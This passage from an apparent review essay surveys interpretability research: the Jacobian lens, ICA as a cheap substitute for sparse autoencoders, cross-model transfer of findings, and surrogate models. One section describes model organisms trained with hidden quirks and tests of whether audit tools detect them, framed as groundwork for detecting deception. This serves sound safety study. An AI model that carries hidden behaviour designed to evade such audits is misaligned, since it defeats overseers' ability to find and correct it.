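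The choice of models also matters for the argument about diversion. Anyone can compute a lens for almost any open-weight model, but Lin and Chanin list lenses for Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen, and the other collections concentrate on some of the same families. These models are popular, and people would probably have studied them anyway. Their popularity must therefore explain some of the clustering of SAE research on Gemma and Llama, and the availability of ready-made SAEs can explain only the rest.

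At least three papers in the following months built directly on the lens, and two of them are about the method itself. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that a small share of the position pairs in a text accounts for most of what the lens measures. It proposed averaging over only the strongest pairs and treating the rest as noise. This might make a lens clearer, but it could also remove weak but important effects.

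*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v in the model's activations, it multiplies three quantities:

strength in the lens = a(v) × ρτ(v) × ρc(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the model's response to a small push in that direction. The other two measure how consistent the response is, ρτ across distances in the text and ρc across different texts. Suppose two directions both have a ρτ of 0.9, but one has a response of 2 and a ρc of 0.1, while the other has a response of 1 and a ρc of 0.8. The lens gives them strengths of 0.18 and 0.72, so the direction with the smaller response looks four times as strong. A concept that matters a great deal in a few unusual situations could therefore be almost invisible in the lens. The paper also proves that a direction prominent in the lens can account for almost any share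 of the model's activity.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines a 2024 hypothesis that different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. The paper compares language and vision models through the lens and finds that their representations approximately match after a rotation. Its supplement extends the result to video models. As with memorisation and Pythia, the release provided a new way to study an existing question.

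It is too early to tell whether the lens will change what alignment researchers study. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects it to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives. He thinks auditors could come to use it as they use SAEs, and that a lens is easier to make. He expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the lens, along with many unimportant ones.

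### Teams that went around the releases

Some researchers look for methods that take fewer resources than SAEs. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites the resources needed for Gemma Scope as a reason to avoid training a dictionary. Liu is an independent researcher and Han is at the University of Maryland. They instead used independent component analysis (ICA), an established statistical method that has been used on data such as brain scans and images.

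The idea is that a meaningful direction in a model's activations should respond strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest. A random direction mixes many influences, so its values tend to follow a bell curve. ICA looks for the directions whose values depart furthest from one. Liu and Han scale each activation x to length 1, subtract the average μ, and apply a matrix K that gives every direction the same variance. A rotation W then turns the result towards the least bell-shaped directions:

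s = WK(x/‖x‖ − μ)

Each entry in s is one component's score, which can be positive or negative. Only W has to be found by a search, which often fails on language models because a few huge activations dominate it. With standard settings and a million activations, the search succeeded on only 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Scaling the activations and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had settled raised this to 10 layers.

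Google DeepMind used 4,000 times as many activations for its smallest SAEs. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a million activations take up about 9 gigabytes instead of 37 terabytes. But ICA produces a much shorter list of concepts, because it can't find more components than there are numbers in each activation. For this model, that limit is about a seventh of the size of the smallest Gemma Scope dictionary.

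Liu and Han report that ICA is competitive with public SAEs when a classifier may use only a few components, and better at removing one concept with few changes. The first result is fairly modest, because Kantamneni and colleagues had already shown that SAEs offer little advantage over ordinary classifiers. The second is more interesting for anyone who wants to edit a model. Liu and Han describe ICA as a first look that can show where a full dictionary would be worthwhile. The project's website, *ICA Lens*, has a guide to applying the method to one layer of a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

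Even so, the project relied on the releases it was trying to do without. It studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, which all have public SAEs, and took its activations from the places those SAEs cover. Liu and Han needed the SAEs for comparison, because they had to show that their new method could match the established one. This is easiest on models that already have public SAEs.

A team can also use a public release and train a replacement for part of it as a check. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests four public sets of SAEs for small Pythia models. It also trains eight new SAEs at the same layers of the 70-million-parameter model, on about 200 million activations each, a twentieth of the smallest amount used for Gemma Scope. A problem that appears only in the public SAEs probably comes from how they were trained, while one that also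 appears in all eight new SAEs is more likely to come from the method. A small team can do this extra training on a model this small.

None of these histories shows what the same people would have done otherwise. Without Gemma Scope 2, Chopra might have studied fine-tuning with simple classifiers, trained his own SAE, or chosen a different subject. Interviews could help, especially if researchers asked people about their plans before a release and again a year later.

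*ICA Lens* is unusual in stating its motivation, which was to find a cheaper alternative to SAEs. A complete, free set of SAEs might have removed that motive, but the team went ahead even though Alibaba had, two months before the paper appeared, released SAEs for the Qwen model they used.

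## Whether findings carry over to other models

Teams that all study the same model can be right about it and still be wrong about other models. Suppose a pattern exists in 60% of language models. If ten careful teams study one randomly chosen model, there is a 60% chance that they all find the pattern. If each team studies a different model, chosen at random, the chance that all ten find it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Unanimous agreement is therefore strong evidence of a general pattern when the teams study different models, but weak evidence when they study the same one. Developers train models on similar text with similar designs, so real models aren't independent samples, and agreement across ten of them is somewhat weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

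### What counts as the same mechanism

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no principled way to decide which other models a finding should apply to. Changing a model's architecture, starting weights or training data could change its internal mechanisms. Psychologists can at least try to recruit a representative sample of people, but interpretability researchers have to study whatever models companies and other groups release.

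It is also unclear what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. The attention heads within a layer have no natural order, so there is no reason for head 3 in one model to do the same job as head 3 in another, even if the models have the same design. Trott proposes five ways components could correspond and argues that induction heads are promising on four of them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again.

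| Type of correspondence | What the components share | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Present in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | Similar development across models |
| Positional | They are at a similar depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | They work with the same kinds of components | Paired with a head that attends to the previous token |
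| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights | None cited |

Trott tested timing and position on a simpler component, a head that attends to the token just before the current one. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is the average share of its attention that goes to the previous token:

R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here A(i, j) is the head's attention weight from token i to token j. Trott calculated this for nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints. The whole study ran on a 2022 Mac laptop.

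In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models together explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their strongest heads had higher scores. The heads' position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

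The 95% figure may overstate how closely the models agree on timing. Any set of curves that start low and rise at roughly the same time will look similar, and Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model uses the result. But he deliberately chose an easy case. If a simple component didn't recur in models with the same design and training data, complicated ones would be unlikely to recur across different model families.

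### Findings and components that transferred

More complicated mechanisms can carry over too, at least within Pythia. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues traced used the same overall procedure across model sizes, although larger models used more components. A researcher could therefore expect an explanation of how a small Pythia model completes a sentence to hold for a larger one, but would have to find the relevant attention heads again in the larger model.

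Findings from very small models may not carry over to larger ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared five Pythia sizes, and on several measures the 70-million-parameter model differed from the other four. It got only 30–67% of the answers right, while the larger models got at least 92.9%, so its behavior is weak evidence of how models succeed at the task.

Trained components also sometimes transfer. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 2B also reconstructed the chat version's activations well, which gives some support for the use of base-model SAEs in *Pando*. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a natural language autoencoder trained for one model can describe lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss of accuracy.

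*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) goes further by reusing a component across model families. The researchers kept Anthropic's autoencoder for layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B unchanged and trained small adapters to translate other models' activations into a form it could take as input. To measure how much information survived, they trained a classifier on the autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations. The classifier was 95.3% accurate on Qwen, 88.2–94.4% on the other models used as sources, and 84.9% on OLMo.

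This could save a small team a lot of money, because adapters are much cheaper than a new autoencoder. But a classifier can only show that the descriptions preserve the distinctions it was trained to make. If another model represents something that Qwen doesn't, the translation might lose it or replace it with the nearest thing Qwen does represent.

Difficulties can also carry over from one model to another. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. How well steering worked depended mostly on the target behaviour rather than on the model. Someone who can't steer a behaviour in one model therefore has some reason to expect difficulty in another.

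### Similar answers for different reasons

Alignment researchers often want to use an open-weight model to learn about a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested how far this is justified. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they measured how strongly a model favoured one answer, then removed one sentence at a time to see how much each mattered.

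The table gives the median r² for pairs of models, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship between the two models' values and 0 means none.

| What the team compared | Two open models | An open and a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for one answer | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Effect of removing each sentence | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.90 | Not available |
| Size of the internal change after removal | 0.84 | Not available |
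| How far that change points towards one answer | 0.20 | Not available |

The models were more alike in their answers than in which sentences affected those answers. Their attention patterns were very similar, but one model's attention barely predicted which sentences affected another's answer, with a median r² of 0.005 between open models. A measurement can therefore give similar results in every model and still poorly explain what any of them does.

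Models agree on answers partly because good models tend to be right. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 across all questions, but when the questions were split by which of the two answers was correct, it was only 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. When both models in a pair answered correctly, they agreed more about the sentences than about how strongly to favour the answer.

The closed models were no harder to predict from open ones than the open models were from each other, which is encouraging for researchers who can't see inside a closed model. But this result covers only classification tasks and models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The team couldn't include Claude or GPT-5 because their providers don't give users the necessary probabilities.

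Methods for changing a model's behaviour can fail to transfer even between open models of similar size. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested DoLa, a method meant to make models more truthful. DoLa compares the word probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier layer and favours the words whose probability has risen most. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family.

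On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B. Pythia 6.9B improved by 3 percentage points, and Qwen 2 7B got 2 points worse. Adjusting DoLa's settings didn't change this pattern. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that the method relies on a false assumption, that facts emerge gradually through the layers. In the models they examined, right and wrong answers became likely at the same layer.

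The team also tested two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found large differences between models. For DoLa, testing any one of the five similar-sized models that didn't improve would have raised doubts.

### The model organism lottery

To test whether an interpretability tool can find hidden behaviour, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. They often use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the usual training methods make the quirks unrealistically easy to find. The project came out of LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme in London.

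The team used two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk it compared seven training methods. Three of them add the quirk to a finished model through

- example conversations that show it;
- synthetic documents, such as news articles, that contain it indirectly;
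- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and trains the model to prefer the one with the quirk.

The team used each of these with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six. For the seventh, it repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into the data. This is closer to how a model might pick up an unwanted habit during development, and it was possible only because the Allen Institute had published OLMo's training data as well as its weights.

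A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the team adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when prompted. Nearly all had rates within 6 percentage points of the version with the quirk built into OLMo's DPO stage. The team also left out a group of submarine models whose ordinary answers revealed the quirk.

It then tried four interpretability methods, including the Jacobian lens. The clearest results came from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle answered questions about activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and a second language model used the answers to guess the quirk.

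The team also trained 96 "students", fresh models that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher.

| How the model acquired its quirk | How often the oracle led to the right answer |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| DPO with the quirk built into the original data | 10.8% |
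| Imitating a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

An oracle could therefore look fairly good or nearly useless depending on how the test models were made. No simple rule predicted which models would be hard. Adding unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the base model altered the ranking of training methods for the cake quirk but hardly affected it for Italian food. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, although the team had the resources to test this only for the cake quirk.

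The tests were easier than most real audits, because the tools could compare each model with a version from before it acquired the quirk. The models were also small and the quirks harmless, so the results don't show how well these tools would detect deception in a large model.

If a group releases model organisms all made in one way, every team that tests a tool on them could get the same misleading result. Adding more models doesn't solve this if they are too similar. The 720 models in *Pando*, for example, all started from the same Gemma chat model. Szablewski and colleagues published their own models and student models, so anyone can now test a tool on several kinds of quirk without first training the models.

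### Failures with several possible causes

One outside attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens used GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters. It compared the lens with an older method called the logit lens, which treats an activation from any layer as if it were the final one:

scores = U · norm(h)

This is the Jacobian lens without the matrix J, which is supposed to correct for differences between layers. The experimenter, a self-described beginner working on an Intel Mac, used two measures.

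The first measure was how highly each lens ranked the token that the model considered most likely to come next, on 60 prompts that hadn't been used to make the Jacobian lens. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, and at the remaining layer the two lenses differed by one rank. The second measure was the probability each lens gave to the next five tokens in the text. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens gave them probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did.

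A coding error is possible but not especially likely, because replacing J with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly and the derivatives matched direct measurements. Using 150 texts instead of 30 to make the lens didn't help.

But the first measure is a poor test of the Jacobian lens. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading the lens's output as a prediction of the next token, because the output shows what the model could go on to talk about. Lin and Chanin give the example of asking Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spiders", although the answer is "eight", and the GPT-2 test would count this as a mistake. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the lens works best in a band of middle layers, so losing at the earliest layers isn't very informative.

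The second measure is fairer because it looks further ahead, but it misses any concept the model uses without naming. Even so, the size of the gap suggests something else was wrong. One possible cause is the first few tokens of each text, which can produce unusually large activations. Leaving out the first 32 tokens improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the logit lens still performed much better.

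The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens had less to correct there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the logit lens fails completely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

There is little evidence here of a general problem with small models. On the second measure, the gap was smaller for the larger GPT-2 (5.0 to 7.3 on a logarithmic scale) than for the smaller one (8 to 9), although the experimenter thought the larger model did worse because the gap widened for tokens further ahead. The comparison is rough because the two models have different numbers of layers.

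*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) had better results with Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model. It used the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to look for answers that the model represented internally but suppressed. The Jacobian lens found slightly more at every depth, including 25 against 21 in the band where it should work best. When the model processed a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens also picked up several painters' names early on, where the logit lens showed nothing relevant.

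Much of the GPT-2 failure therefore probably comes from the choice of test, and some from GPT-2's peculiarities. An easy check would be to run the same two measures on a Qwen model in which the Jacobian lens is known to reveal intermediate steps. If the logit lens did better there too, the likely problem would be the measures, and if it did worse, the likely problem would be GPT-2.

Results from a small natural language autoencoder are also hard to interpret. Andy Xu trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Lin and Chanin made it available on Neuronpedia in July 2026. They found it surprisingly usable for simple concepts but couldn't reproduce the rhyme planning that Anthropic had found in Claude. This may be because the autoencoder missed the plan or because the model had none. A sensible first step would be to test whether the model can write rhyming couplets at all,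 though it could do so without planning ahead.

It is also unclear why transcoders outperformed SAEs on GPT-2 Small but not on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's MLPs have a different design, JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders, and the two research teams used different training settings. With so many differences, nobody can tell whether the original advantage was specific to GPT-2. Training both transcoders and SAEs on both models with the same code would help separate these explanations.

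### Cheap checks on a second model

Researchers often leave tests on other models to future work. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested only the chat version of Llama 2 7B, on 36 datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still lists replication across more models as a next step. A full replication can be expensive, but a small team can usually repeat a paper's main experiment on one model from another family.

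The second model should be good enough at the task for a failure to replicate to be informative, and it should differ from the first in more than size. Llama 3.1 8B is a more demanding check on a Gemma 2 9B result than Gemma 2 2B is, and both Llama 3.1 and Gemma have public SAEs. TransformerLens and the ready-made Jacobian lenses on Neuronpedia save much of the setup, but settings may still need adjusting. Lin and Chanin found it easy to push smaller models too far when swapping one concept for another, so they had to intervene at fewer layers.

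Researchers should also search the second model's layers instead of reusing the layer number from the first. Layer 20 is nearly halfway through Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, but almost two-thirds of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. Trott's results suggest that even relative depth is only a rough guide.

A team can test a closed model by removing sentences from the prompt and checking whether its answers change as the open model's do. The test doesn't require access to activations, but the provider must report probabilities. It can show that the two models rely on different parts of the prompt, though it can't confirm an internal mechanism.

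If a team can't do any of this, it can at least limit its claims to what it tested. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the methods supported. For example, if changing an activation makes a model refuse more of the tested requests, this shows that the activation can influence refusals. It doesn't show that the researchers have found the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the same change would stop a new jailbreak.

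When a result differs between two models, the team can use the extra Pythia seeds to estimate how much variation to expect by chance. The weights of nine 160-million-parameter models take up less than 3 GB at two bytes per parameter, so an ordinary laptop can run them one after another. If the result varies as much among those nine as it did between the two original models, the difference may have nothing to do with model family.
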